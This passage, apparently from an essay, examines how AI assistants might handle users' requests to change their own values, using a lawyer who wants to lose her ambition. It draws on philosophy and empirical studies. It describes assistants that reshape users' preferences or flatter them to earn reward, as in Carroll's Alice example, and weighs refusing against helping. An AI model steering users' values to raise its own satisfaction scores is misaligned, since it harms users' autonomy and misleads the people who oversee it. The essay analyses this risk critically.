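Another approach gives every self some say. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) bases a decision rule on his idea that a person is a collective of selves. For each possible outcome, the person takes a weighted average of how good those selves would find it. They then multiply each average by the outcome's probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

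Suppose the lawyer gives her later self a weight of *w* and her present self 1 − *w*, leaving past selves aside for now. Without treatment, both selves rate each year 6, so the average is 6. In case A, treatment averages 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w*, or 4 + 5*w*, which is higher than 6 if *w* is above 0.4. In case B, treatment averages more than 6 whatever the weights. In case C, it averages 7 − 4*w*, which is higher than 6 only if *w* is below 0.25. With equal weights, she should therefore accept treatment in cases A and B and refuse it in case C.

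Pettigrew suggests that the weights should depend on how closely the selves are connected, such as through shared memories and beliefs, similar values, or having benefited from another self's sacrifices. Someone who has lost her ambition shares fewer of the lawyer's values than someone who has kept it, so her weight in case A might fall below 0.4. This would help stop an assistant from justifying a drastic change on the grounds that the person it produces would be delighted with it. But the same rule would also have a cruel man give less weight to the views of the kind man he could become.

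Connections are also hard to turn into numbers. If one assistant gave the later self a weight of 0.35 and another gave it 0.45, they would offer opposite advice in case A, and nothing the lawyer could tell them would show which weight was correct.

The two selves' scores are also hard to compare. Pettigrew points out that averaging their values without a common scale is like averaging temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the treatment only made the lawyer score everything three points higher, her 9 for a quiet year would mean what a 6 means now, and the quiet life's apparent advantage would disappear.

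The result can depend on how someone describes the outcomes. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. If he considers only whether he becomes her parent, adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. If he also distinguishes between Sophie turning out introverted and extroverted, adopting scores 0, because his values would change as he got to know her. He recommends describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of the selves would care about. An assistant would therefore have to work out, before the change, what the lawyer will care about after it.

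Despite these difficulties, the theory identifies a mistake in the argument "she'll be glad afterwards". Pettigrew imagines a choice between two meals, each served with a pill that changes the diner's tastes. The first meal includes lemon sorbet, and its pill makes the diner love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second includes chocolate ice cream, and its pill makes the diner hate both desserts, but the ice cream slightly less. The first meal is plainly better, even though the diner will wish the dessert had been ice cream. A diner who chooses the second will hate the ice cream but be glad it wasn't sorbet.

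The lawyer could be glad in the same way. Suppose treatment left her scoring an ambitious year at 1 and a quiet one at 4. She would say every year that she was glad she had changed, even though she scored her life at 4 and her earlier self had scored hers at 6. An assistant that asked only whether she wanted her ambition back would miss this drop.

Once the treatment is over, the ambitious lawyer is a past self, which raises the further problem of how much her wishes should still count. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew disagrees, and gives the example of Blandine, who spent years training to be a musician and then suddenly came to care only about physics. She may reasonably give some weight to the musician's wishes, because that self's hard work helped her win her university place. The lawyer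 may likewise feel that she owes something to her former self, who earned the money she now lives on. She could reasonably finish her former self's last case, but it would be much less reasonable for an assistant to insist that she do so.

### Which self an adviser should use as its guide

An assistant needs a working picture of its user and a way to update it, because it can't recalculate weights at the start of each conversation. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal AI adviser with two models of the user, one of who they are and one of who they want to become. The adviser's advice aims to bring the two closer together.

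The difficulty comes when the user rejects the adviser's picture of his values. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to accept a meat dish from a host, and the adviser reminds him that he wants to give up meat. He replies that he doesn't. Lang suggests that the adviser's model of him may have been wrong from the start, that his values may have changed, or that he may still hold them and be making an excuse. An adviser that keeps to the values he started with ("drops anchor") may miss a real change, while one that accepts whatever he now says ("chases the horizon") may encourage every lapse.

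Lang proposes that the adviser and the user reason together. The adviser asks what changed and why, explains its own doubts, and asks for more justification if the change is sudden, large and poorly explained. It can withhold its agreement but can't veto the user's choice. If a user says he "no longer" cares about animals, that suggests his values changed, while if he says he "never" did, that suggests the adviser's model of him was wrong. If he feels guilty or feels he has betrayed himself, his explanation may be an excuse.

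These signs work better for ordinary changes than for requested ones. If a drug removed the lawyer's ambition overnight, the change would be sudden and large, and she might have no reason to give except the drug. She would face the most questions under Lang's standard even though her new values were real. The drug might also have removed the guilt that would otherwise reveal an excuse. The assistant should therefore accept the treatment as an explanation for her new preferences and ask only about the effects she did not request.

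People also change their answers when nothing has happened to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person did at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and saw six of the comparisons twice in every session. Their answers to the same comparison changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to become less consistent for no clear reason.

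Choosing between strangers is different from deciding how to live, so these rates may not apply to the lawyer. But they show why an assistant shouldn't treat one surprising answer as a new set of values. If she gave an untypical answer 20% of the time by chance, and her answers were independent, she would give one on all three separate occasions only 0.8% of the time. Real answers are less independent, since a bad month can affect all three, so the occasions should be far apart.

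Updating too slowly also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents a mathematical model in which users and assistants influence each other. At each step, the assistant moves its estimate of the user's values a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values. Meanwhile, the user's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because the assistant's suggestions reflect that estimate.

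Suppose the lawyer's old values are at 0 and her new ones at 1, and the assistant's model of her is still at 0. If nothing else influences her, these two rules bring both her values and the assistant's model of them to λ/(λ + α). With λ and α both at 0.1, she ends up halfway back to her old values without having decided to return. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.4, she settles at 0.8. Nobody has measured these fractions in real users, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. For example, the assistant might keep suggesting conferences and reminding her about rivals, and after a while she might start going to the conferences.

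The model also allows for what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. People use an assistant more when it matches their values, whether or not those values suit their circumstances. For example, the lawyer and her assistant could agree completely about her quiet life while her savings ran out.

The assistant should probably update its view of some preferences faster than others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, from immediate wants through practical goals to identity and lasting values. If the lawyer says she is too tired for dinner, the assistant can cancel it at once, but if she says she no longer cares about her clients, it should wait for more evidence before rearranging her working life. The paper also cites decades of research showing that people partly form their preferences while answering questions about them. "Are you enjoying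 the rest?" and "Do you miss winning?" could draw different answers from her on the same day, so the assistant should vary how it asks.

### Why easily satisfied users raise an AI's score

An assistant that aims only to give people what they want can succeed by getting better at satisfying their wants or by changing those wants into ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman called Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The developers had trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing worries about health produced more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. So it reassures her, and she ends up eating badly without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

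This doesn't require the AI to have any wish to control her. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have without the AI. They consider a simple case with two possible reward functions and a permanent change from one to the other. They prove that if the AI can achieve a higher average real-time reward after the change than the best it could achieve without it, the incentive always appears once the AI plans far enough ahead.

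Suppose that, in case A, losing her ambition gave the lawyer three miserable years, which she scored at 0 each, followed by quiet years that she scored at 9 each. Over eight years, changing her would bring 45 points, compared with 48 for leaving her alone. Over ten years, it would bring 63 compared with 60, so extending the plan by two years would favour changing her. Shorter plans don't fully solve the problem, since they can encourage other kinds of influence, such as clickbait.

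Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward to the way some recommendation systems learn from clicks, and final reward to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. An answer can then score well because it flattered or misled the person judging it. The comparison is approximate, but it fits chatbots' known tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

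Requested changes make the incentive harder to detect. If an assistant began praising quiet lives without being asked, the lawyer might wonder why, and her friends might warn her. Once she has asked for help to lose her ambition, she and her friends would expect such praise. She also hasn't specified how much ambition she wants to lose. She might score a quiet year with friends and a little legal work at 9, but a year of undemanding days and pleasant conversations with the assistant at 10. An assistant maximising real-time reward would aim for the second life, and could describe every step towards it as doing what she asked.

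The user is also unusually easy to influence, because she has asked to be persuaded, and open persuasion moves people much more than covert argument does. So the incentive could matter most when the user has invited the influence.

Asking her afterwards whether she minds would not solve this, because the influence may have caused her to approve. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes a man whose government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to get him to adopt a child. Once he loves the child, he is glad of it.

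A better safeguard would separate the assistant's reward from her later contentment. Developers could leave her later satisfaction out of the training data for this task, and someone other than the assistant could compare the result with a note she wrote before the change about what she wanted to gain and keep. Her earlier wishes would then be the standard for judging the assistant, but they would not bind the later lawyer, who could still disregard the note and give up law altogether. The assistant would get no credit for leading her to do so.

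### When the later self wants to go back

Suppose case C is true. Two years after the treatment, the lawyer says that she hates her quiet life and wants her ambition back. With eight years left, she now scores staying as she is at 24 and returning at 48. An assistant that still maximised her initial reward would refuse. It would rely on her earlier scores, 56 for eight quiet years and 48 for eight ambitious ones, even though they rest on a prediction that she now knows was false.

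Stopping a change and reversing it need different rules. If the treatment is ongoing, the assistant should help her stop immediately, for the reasons that applied to the clinic. Reversal is a new identity-altering change with its own risks, and it would replace the woman asking for it with someone who might ask for something else.

The simplest rule is to always obey the later self. This respects the person who has to live with the result, and she has information that her earlier self lacked. But it would treat a complaint after one lonely weekend the same as two years of regret. It could also lead to a cycle. If the reversal restored the earlier lawyer exactly, she would score a quiet year at 7 and an ambitious one at 6, and would ask for the treatment again. Only knowing that she had tried it and scored it at 3 would break the cycle, so the assistant should keep a record of what each self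 said.

A second rule is to obey after a settling period. The assistant could ask the lawyer three times over three months, and help her if she gave the same answer each time. If her regret is real, she loses 0.75 points by spending a quarter of a year at 3 instead of 6, compared with the 24 she stands to gain over eight years. That loss is worth accepting to avoid a mistake, but it would be too great for someone in despair, or if the chance to reverse the change were about to disappear. Any treatment that is still altering her should stop during the delay. Otherwise she might drop her request only because the treatment had continued to work.

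The third rule is to follow conditions agreed beforehand. The lawyer could write, "If I ask for my ambition back in two different months, help me and don't argue. If I ask just after a colleague's promotion, show me this note first." Such conditions can reflect things only she knows about herself, and her later self can rely on them as a promise. But the earlier self can't foresee everything, and she may be the wrong person to set limits. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to the idea that a rational person should always stick to the plan she once thought best, because if the plan covered her whole life, she could never form new preferences and act on them.

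| What happens | Always obey the later self | Obey after a settling period | Follow agreed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to go back for one bad week | Reverses too soon | The wish passes | Depends on whether she foresaw it |
| She regrets the change for months | Reverses at once | Reverses after a delay | Reverses if the conditions allow it |
| She is delighted, but by her earlier standards has lost a great deal | No request comes | No request comes | The assistant can raise the subject once |
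| The change has left her unable to question it | Preserves the damage | Preserves the damage | May allow others to restore her judgement |

The best arrangement combines the rules. Agreed conditions should apply first, because the earlier self wrote them and the later self can invoke them. They may make reversal quicker or require the assistant to show her a note, but they should not be able to forbid reversal while she can still make the decision. If they obstruct reversal in that case, a settling period should be enough to override them. If she can no longer make the decision, the conditions can have more force, as they do in a self-binding directive.

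The same arrangement applies to the lawyer who told her assistant to ask in a year whether she missed her old life, and then told it to drop the subject. Her earlier self was entitled to have the question asked, so the assistant should tell her once that she had wanted it taken seriously, show her the reasons she gave, and ask whether she would like to answer. She may still decline, and if she does, the assistant should drop the subject.

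None of these rules does much for the lawyer in case A, who acted on impulse, lost a life she valued, and is now delighted. She will never ask to go back, and if the assistant brings it up, she will be competent to refuse and will do so. Only something done before the treatment could have protected what she lost.

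## Whether the assistant should help, question or refuse

The lawyer's first request for the change may be the last chance to protect what she values now. Her assistant could help, question her, refer her to someone better qualified, ask her to wait, or refuse.

### The case for helping

Adults are already allowed to change themselves drastically. They enter monasteries, emigrate, spend years in therapy and take drugs that change how they react to almost everything. Nobody makes them prove first that they will approve of the change later. If a lawyer may leave her firm for a convent, it is hard to see why she may not ask an assistant to help her care less about making partner.

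An assistant that refused her would also be taking a side. If it would help her colleague become more driven but wouldn't help her become less so, it would be enforcing an idea of how lawyers should live that came from an AI company that has never met her.

People also disagree about how much protection they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what 1,500 people across 75 countries wrote about how an AI should behave. Some wanted guardrails and others rejected them. People often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Their answers were first thoughts about AI in general, averaging 40 words, and did not concern requests to change oneself. Still, they suggest that an assistant should be cautious by default and let users ask for more or less caution.

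The examples of joining a monastery and emigrating support helping people with slow changes that they can abandon, but they offer less support for helping someone remove an ambition overnight. A novice usually spends years in the community before taking final vows and can leave at any time before then, and most emigrants can go home.

### The case for refusing

The ambitious lawyer can argue with her assistant now, but her future self, who might spend thirty years missing her work, cannot yet object. We usually let people take risks with their own lives partly because they know best what they will mind. The lawyer knows what she minds now, but that may be a poor guide to what she will mind afterwards.

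But the same is true if the assistant refuses. The lawyer may become an exhausted partner who, at sixty, wishes she had changed, and the assistant can't consult that later self tonight either. So the inability to consult her later self does not by itself favour refusal. But if she stays as she is, she can ask again next year, while an irreversible change would end the matter. This is a good reason for caution about irreversible changes, though a weaker one if she is suffering badly in the meantime.

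An assistant has a stronger reason for caution when a change would destroy the person's capacity to object to it. When an assistant gives bad tax advice, users complain and its developers can correct it. If it helped thousands of believers become unshakeably certain of their beliefs, none of them would complain about their certainty, however much it harmed them, and the developers would see only satisfied users.

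Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery supports refusing such requests, but other philosophers have challenged it. Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free society would let people sell themselves. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Self* (1986), thought a person's authority over his own life could extend even to giving up that authority. But he also thought the state could reasonably refuse to recognise slavery contracts, because it cannot reliably tell whether someone has agreed voluntarily. Another reply is that Mill's argument would also rule out joining an army or taking out a mortgage, since people give up some future freedom when they do either.

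The last reply is weak in the believer's case, because a soldier or a monk under vows can still decide that he made a mistake. Nozick's reply is stronger, but it concerns what others may forbid. Even if a man has a right to sell himself, nobody has to draw up the contract, so an assistant may decline to help.

Mill concluded that the law should not enforce a slavery contract. A court can decline to return an escaped slave, who then goes free. The believer's procedure would need no court, because his altered mind would enforce it. Since nobody could decline to enforce it later, anyone who accepts Mill's argument has to apply it before the procedure. Feinberg's worry about whether the choice is voluntary is also greater for an assistant, which may have only a few typed messages to go on.

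### Whether losing continuity is itself a harm

Some people would object to far more of these requests because they think breaking someone's psychological continuity harms that person, whatever they get in return. But most of the requests, including the lawyer's, would leave continuity intact and remove only some connectedness, so the objection has to be that losing connectedness is a harm.

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes a case that seems to support this. He imagines being married to Sam and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that would replace these attachments with a desire for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. His new desires would be easier to satisfy, so he would get more of what he wanted over his lifetime, but many people would still think the pill was bad for him.

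The loss of connectedness could explain why, but so could the simpler fact that he would abandon Sam and the work he loves. To separate the two explanations, suppose a different pill changed hundreds of his trivial preferences, such as his favourite colours and how he takes his coffee. That pill would break more direct links than losing his love for Sam would, but it would hardly matter. Arneson's pill therefore seems bad because of which links it breaks, not how many.

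A more moderate proposal is that a change benefits someone only if the gain in welfare outweighs the loss of identity. This would explain why Arneson's pill needs far more justification than a new taste in music. It also rules out the argument that any change is good if it makes a person easier to satisfy.

But a miserable or vicious self may not be worth preserving. A man who has been depressed since he was fifteen may have built his habits, opinions and friendships around the illness. Curing him could change him more than it would change someone who fell ill last spring, so under the proposal, treating him would require a larger benefit even though he has suffered longer. A bully who became kind might also lose much of his identity, and few people would count that against the change.

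Defenders could reply that only the loss of things worth keeping should count, such as the depressed man's loyalty to his friends or the bully's patience with his dog. That rule is better, but it no longer depends on how much of a person's identity is lost. An assistant following it would ask the lawyer what she would be sorry to lose, rather than estimate how much of her identity would survive.

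A large change is still a reason for more caution, because it is more likely to upset the people who depend on the user. It also leaves the user with fewer of their old values to judge the result by.

### When small changes add up

Suppose developers turned that warning into a rule that the assistant must refuse any single change that would remove more than 10% of a user's psychological links. The lawyer asks for a 5% change every month. If each one removes 5% of whatever original links remain, she has 54% of them after a year and 29% after two. She has become a very different person without breaking the rule because, as with Gandhi's pills, it applies to each change separately.

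The developers could instead limit the total change, such as to 30% from the day she first used the assistant. But people also change without help. If she loses 3% of her remaining links each year through ordinary life, she will pass the limit in the twelfth year, and the assistant will start refusing requests even though it has never changed her. The developers could avoid this by counting only the changes the assistant helped with, but they would then miss the effects of the drug she got from a clinic and the coaching from another assistant.

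No one can measure these percentages in a real person, and a small change can matter more than a large one. For example, if the assistant made her slightly more willing to accept its suggestions, that would affect every later request.

A threshold is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask questions than for deciding when to refuse. After several requests in the same direction, the assistant could show her all of them alongside the note she wrote at the beginning, and ask whether she would choose the combined change.

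### Whether the request is the person's own

Suppose the lawyer's husband has threatened to leave unless she stops caring so much about work. Wanting to save a marriage is a good reason to change, and if an assistant accepted only wishes that nobody else had influenced, it would have to refuse everyone. But it can ask whether she would still want the change if he withdrew the threat. If she says no, her request is still valid, but the threat is the first thing to work on. She might also find that he wants her home for dinner, which she could manage by adjusting her work schedule without changing her values.

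Some people make these requests under severe pressure. A nineteen-year-old might ask an assistant to help him stop being attracted to men, because his parents will otherwise stop paying for university. The American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that attempts to change sexual orientation are unlikely to succeed and carry some risk of harm. The assistant should decline and tell him why. It can help him find money, somewhere to live and someone he can safely talk to.

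The assistant should also check whether the idea was its own. If the lawyer complained about her hours and the assistant first suggested that ambition was the problem, her request may partly repeat that suggestion. The assistant can easily look this up if the history is saved. It can also ask her to explain in her own words why she wants the change, since she may find that she can only repeat what the assistant told her.

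### Disempowerment in real conversations

People sometimes let an assistant decide what they should value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not match those values. Transcripts rarely reveal someone's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these problems. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and wrote summaries that the researchers could group into patterns while protecting users' privacy.

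| What the researchers looked for | How often they found it |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| A severely vulnerable user | About 1 in 300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
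| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs that a user's value judgements had become distorted | None |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% of those on software. Requests to change oneself are likely to come up in the more personal conversations.

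The ratings are approximate. The larger model's ratings were within one level of the human raters' more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "mild" rating would count as agreeing with a "moderate" one.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish distorted values from ordinary development by who does the judging. They do not treat every change in behaviour, lost skill or act of deference as disempowering. They rate a conversation "none" for value judgements if the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. The rating is "moderate" if the AI becomes the arbiter of right and wrong, as when she regularly asks it whether she is a good person, and "severe" if she systematically hands her moral judgement over to it. So the lawyer has developed if an assistant helps her work out that she cares more about her friends than about winning, but if she asks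 whether ambition is shallow and adopts the answer, the assistant's values may have replaced hers.

This test is practical because an assistant can apply it during a conversation. It is less helpful when she asks to change her values, because it is unclear whether her judgements should be true to the values she has or the ones she wants.

The researchers found no actual distortion of value judgements, but this is not reassuring, because they looked for signs such as regret, which a person whose values had thoroughly changed would not express. They warn that distortion can happen without the person noticing. They could also see only one conversation at a time, although they expect the effects to compound, since someone who acts on values that aren't their own gradually ends up with a life that reflects those values.

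In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with at least moderate potential for disempowerment. A thumbs-up is therefore poor evidence that the assistant was right to help.

### What the developers' rules leave undecided

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for cases like these. Anthropic trains its general-access models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec and announced the current version on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises the current version's definitions of agency and care. The ban on manipulation comes from the red lines in the *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has kept those red lines unchanged, according to *OpenAI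 Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, while voicing any concerns | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves |
| Wellbeing | Give weight to users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic | Attend to people's circumstances, and raise things they might have overlooked |
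| Manipulation | Treat flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive | Do not allow models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy |

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. For the lawyer, both approaches would lead to much the same conversation, in which the assistant raises its concerns, helps her think and leaves the decision to her.

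Askell and colleagues are less clear about whose judgement counts once the lawyer has changed. They accept a user's reliance on an assistant if the user would endorse it on reflection. The lawyer might reject her dependence on a coaching assistant if she reflected today, but endorse it after a year of coaching. Her "long-term flourishing" is ambiguous in the same way, because her earlier and later selves may disagree about what flourishing is.

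OpenAI gives the example of a user who might regret sending an angry email. A model may help him reflect, but must not treat its prediction of what he would eventually decide as a decision he has already made. The same rule rightly forbids an assistant to change the lawyer unasked on the grounds that she would be glad afterwards. But the man will judge the email by his usual standards once he calms down, whereas the lawyer wants to change her usual standards.

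The rule for conflicting instructions leaves another gap. In the 2025 version, a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one from the same person, and Mowshowitz reports that the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged. This works well when someone is editing an essay. In the lawyer's case, her order to drop the subject would cancel her earlier request to take her answer seriously, simply because the order came later.

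Neither a general rule against manipulation nor one for autonomy settles what to do when a user asks for hidden influence. Much of the detailed work on wellbeing concerns emergencies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* concentrates on psychosis, mania, self-harm, suicide and emotional reliance on AI, and the lawyer may have none of these problems.

Askell and colleagues admit that it is hard to decide how much latitude to give users. They also advise more caution about instructions that unlock unusual behaviour than about those that make a model more conservative. An assistant can therefore readily agree if the lawyer asks it to question her harder next time, which gives her a way to protect herself. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. Requests like the lawyer's would make better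 examples.

### How an assistant differs from a doctor

Doctors also influence what people want, and they control access to drugs. Sharma and colleagues point out that this gives doctors the potential to disempower patients, which is partly why medicine requires ethical training. A general assistant has no professional licence to lose. Its developer may face lawsuits or regulators, but no medical board can ask the assistant that talked to the lawyer why it agreed.

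An assistant also knows less about the person asking than a doctor would. A doctor can examine her, notice that she has lost weight and, with her permission, speak to her husband. An assistant may have thousands of her messages and still not know that she has barely slept for a week. It is available at three in the morning, when she is most likely to ask on impulse, and she doesn't have to wait for an appointment, by which time she might feel better.

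An assistant's small errors are serious because it talks with so many people. A doctor who thinks everyone works too hard can influence a few thousand patients in a career, while an assistant with the same bias could influence millions of people in the same direction. Rare failures also become numerous. At Sharma and colleagues' rate for severe distortion of beliefs, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with such distortion.

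These differences favour caution, but users can turn to another system within seconds. Suppose 100 people ask for help with a change that would harm 20 of them. If the assistant helps carefully, and its questions and warnings protect half of those 20, 10 people come to harm. If it refuses and 70 of the 100 go to a system that asks nothing, 14 come to harm. Refusal prevents more harm than careful help only if fewer than half go elsewhere. These numbers are invented, and they leave out people who would have benefited from the change but give up after the refusal.

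The availability of a worse system doesn't justify helping with every change. Sometimes the requested change is itself harmful, and asking careful questions wouldn't protect anyone. But when questions could make a real difference, an assistant that refuses too quickly loses its chance to ask them.

### Matching the response to the request

The assistant should normally help a competent adult, asking more questions when more is at stake. It should be more cautious if the change is hard to reverse, would leave the person unable to judge it, or may not be the person's own idea. Even when it refuses, it can usually help with the problem behind the request.

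| Request | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what a drug or therapy does | Information, including what nobody knows | People need it to decide, and may find a worse account elsewhere |
| Become more sociable, or lose a prejudice | Help openly, after asking what the person hopes to gain | The change is gradual, and other people can see whether it is working |
| Stop a traumatic memory hurting | Information and referral to a clinician or trained guide | He keeps the facts, but recalling the trauma may need support |
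| Care less about work, through practice | Questioning, then help with regular reviews | Exhaustion or pressure may explain the wish, but she can stop at any time |
| Lose an ambition overnight (hypothetical) | Delay and independent advice | She can judge the loss by her present values only beforehand |
| Make a major change during mania or a suicidal crisis | Immediate referral, and delay of the change itself | The person may be unable to weigh the decision, but care is urgent |
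| Change to satisfy someone who is making threats | Questioning, and help with the threat first | The wish may disappear when the threat does |
| Take another small step after many others | Questioning about the total, and a pause if it goes beyond the original aim | Each step can look harmless on its own |
| Receive hidden persuasion | Refusal of the secrecy, with an offer to make the same case openly | The person could not tell which new opinions they had reasons for |
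| Acquire a comforting false memory | Refusal, with help to face or reinterpret what happened | It works only if the later self is deceived |
| Become certain beyond the reach of any argument | Refusal, with help to live with doubt | It would destroy the ability to discover a mistake |
| Stop a change that is still under way | Immediate help, with medical referral if stopping suddenly is dangerous | Stopping keeps more choices open, and the earlier request does not bind a competent person |

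## Waiting periods and consent in stages

An assistant can slow down the lawyer's request instead of refusing it or granting it at once. It could impose a waiting period, a fixed delay between the request and the change. It could also use staged consent, making the change in steps and asking for a new decision before each one.

### What a delay can and cannot do

Suppose she makes her request at midnight on a Friday, an hour after learning that she has lost a case. By Monday she may have slept, and the wish may have gone. If it hasn't, she can use the next few weeks to find out what else the treatment does and talk to people who have left her profession. She may also notice that she wants the treatment mainly on days when her husband has complained about her hours. But a delay doesn't always expose pressure, because it gives him more time to apply it. Someone should therefore talk to her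 alone during the wait.

A waiting period won't let her experience what it is like not to care about winning. After six more months she would know more about being ambitious, but she would still have to rely on other people's accounts of living without ambition. Waiting also won't correct a mistake that doesn't depend on her mood. If she wrongly believes that partners never see their children, she will probably still believe it next month unless somebody tells her otherwise.

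### Predicting one's wishes in another mood

The best psychological argument for waiting is that people are bad at predicting what they will want in a different emotional state. The behavioural economist George Loewenstein called this the hot–cold empathy gap. Calm people underestimate how strongly they will feel when they are hungry, angry or in pain, and people in those states underestimate how differently they will see things afterwards.

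In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Some would get it late in the afternoon, when people are usually hungry. In this group, 78% of those who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Their hunger affected the choice even though it had nothing to do with how hungry they would be the following week.

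More serious wishes also change with people's condition. In a study published in 1999 by Harvey Chochinov and colleagues, 168 cancer patients in palliative care marked the strength of their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. The largest change averaged 33 millimetres within 12 hours and 68 within 30 days, though the second figure is bigger partly because a month contains more measurements. Even the 12-hour figure suggests that a doctor who asked only once could get an unrepresentative answer.

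The calm answer isn't always the right one. In a 1984 study of 18 women's preferences about pain relief in childbirth, Jay Christensen-Szalanski found that they tended to want to avoid anaesthesia a month before labour, moved towards wanting it during active labour, and had moved back a month after the birth. The women in labour couldn't reflect calmly, but they knew how much it hurt. The man who survived the assault might likewise tell an assistant at lunchtime that he can live with his memories because he doesn't fully recall how bad they are at night. A wait is therefore most useful if the assistant asks the person in more than one state, not only when they are calm.

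All these feelings come and go by themselves. The studies support waiting for a mood to pass, but they don't show how well people predict what life would be like with different values.

### The waiting periods that already exist

Legislators have imposed delays on several serious decisions, for different reasons.

| Decision | Length | Main exceptions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted dying in Canada, natural death reasonably foreseeable | None since March 2021; 10 days before that | None needed | The old rule gave patients time to reflect |
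| Assisted dying in Canada, natural death not reasonably foreseeable | At least 90 clear days from the start of the first assessment | Shorter if the patient is about to lose capacity and both assessors have finished and agree | Time to explore the patient's situation |
| Assisted dying in Oregon | 15 days between two spoken requests | Patients expected to die sooner | Protection from abuse |
| Sterilisation paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes | 30 to 180 days after consent | 72 hours for premature delivery or emergency abdominal surgery | Preventing coerced sterilisation |
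| Buying a gun in the United States | No general federal wait; 3 to 14 days in some states | Vary by state | Letting anger or a suicidal impulse pass |
| Buying from a doorstep seller in the United States | 3 business days to cancel | Cheap purchases and emergencies, among others | Protection from pressure selling |
| Buying online or from a doorstep seller in the European Union | 14 days to cancel | Goods made to order, among others | Pressure selling, and no chance to inspect goods bought online |

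The two Canadian periods start at different points. Government of Canada's *Medical assistance in dying* explains that the abolished ten days began once a patient had learned that they were eligible. The 90 days begin with the assessment and are meant to give patients and assessors time to examine the case, though patients may also use them to reflect. Barrie 360's *Canada Bill Would Ban MAID for Mental Illness, Allow Advance Requests* (2026) reports that the government introduced Bill C-41 in October. The bill would let people with a degenerative illness ask in advance for an assisted death to take place after they lose capacity, but any refusal or resistance at the time would cancel the request. By contrast, according to the Parliament of Canada, an Alberta law that received assent in May 2026 will limit assisted dying to people whose death is foreseeable within 12 months, once the province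 brings it into force.

Jeanne (2023), a state health official, told an Irish parliamentary committee that a patient in Oregon must also make a written request in front of two witnesses. A 2025 bill proposed cutting the 15-day waiting period to 48 hours, according to Oregon Right to Life, a campaign group that opposed it. The state still described an exemption based on the 15-day period when it published its latest figures in 2026.

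The Medicaid rule, which KFF's *Sterilization Procedures* reproduces, dates from the late 1970s, after doctors had sterilised many poor, Black, Latina and Native American women without proper consent. It also requires the patient to be at least 21. The State of Oregon's *Sterilization Consent Guide*, updated in April 2026, still gives a minimum wait of 30 days and a maximum of 180, after which consent expires. The *Final Federal Sterilization Consent Recommendations* (2023) propose lowering the minimum age to 18, changing the wait and letting consent last a year.

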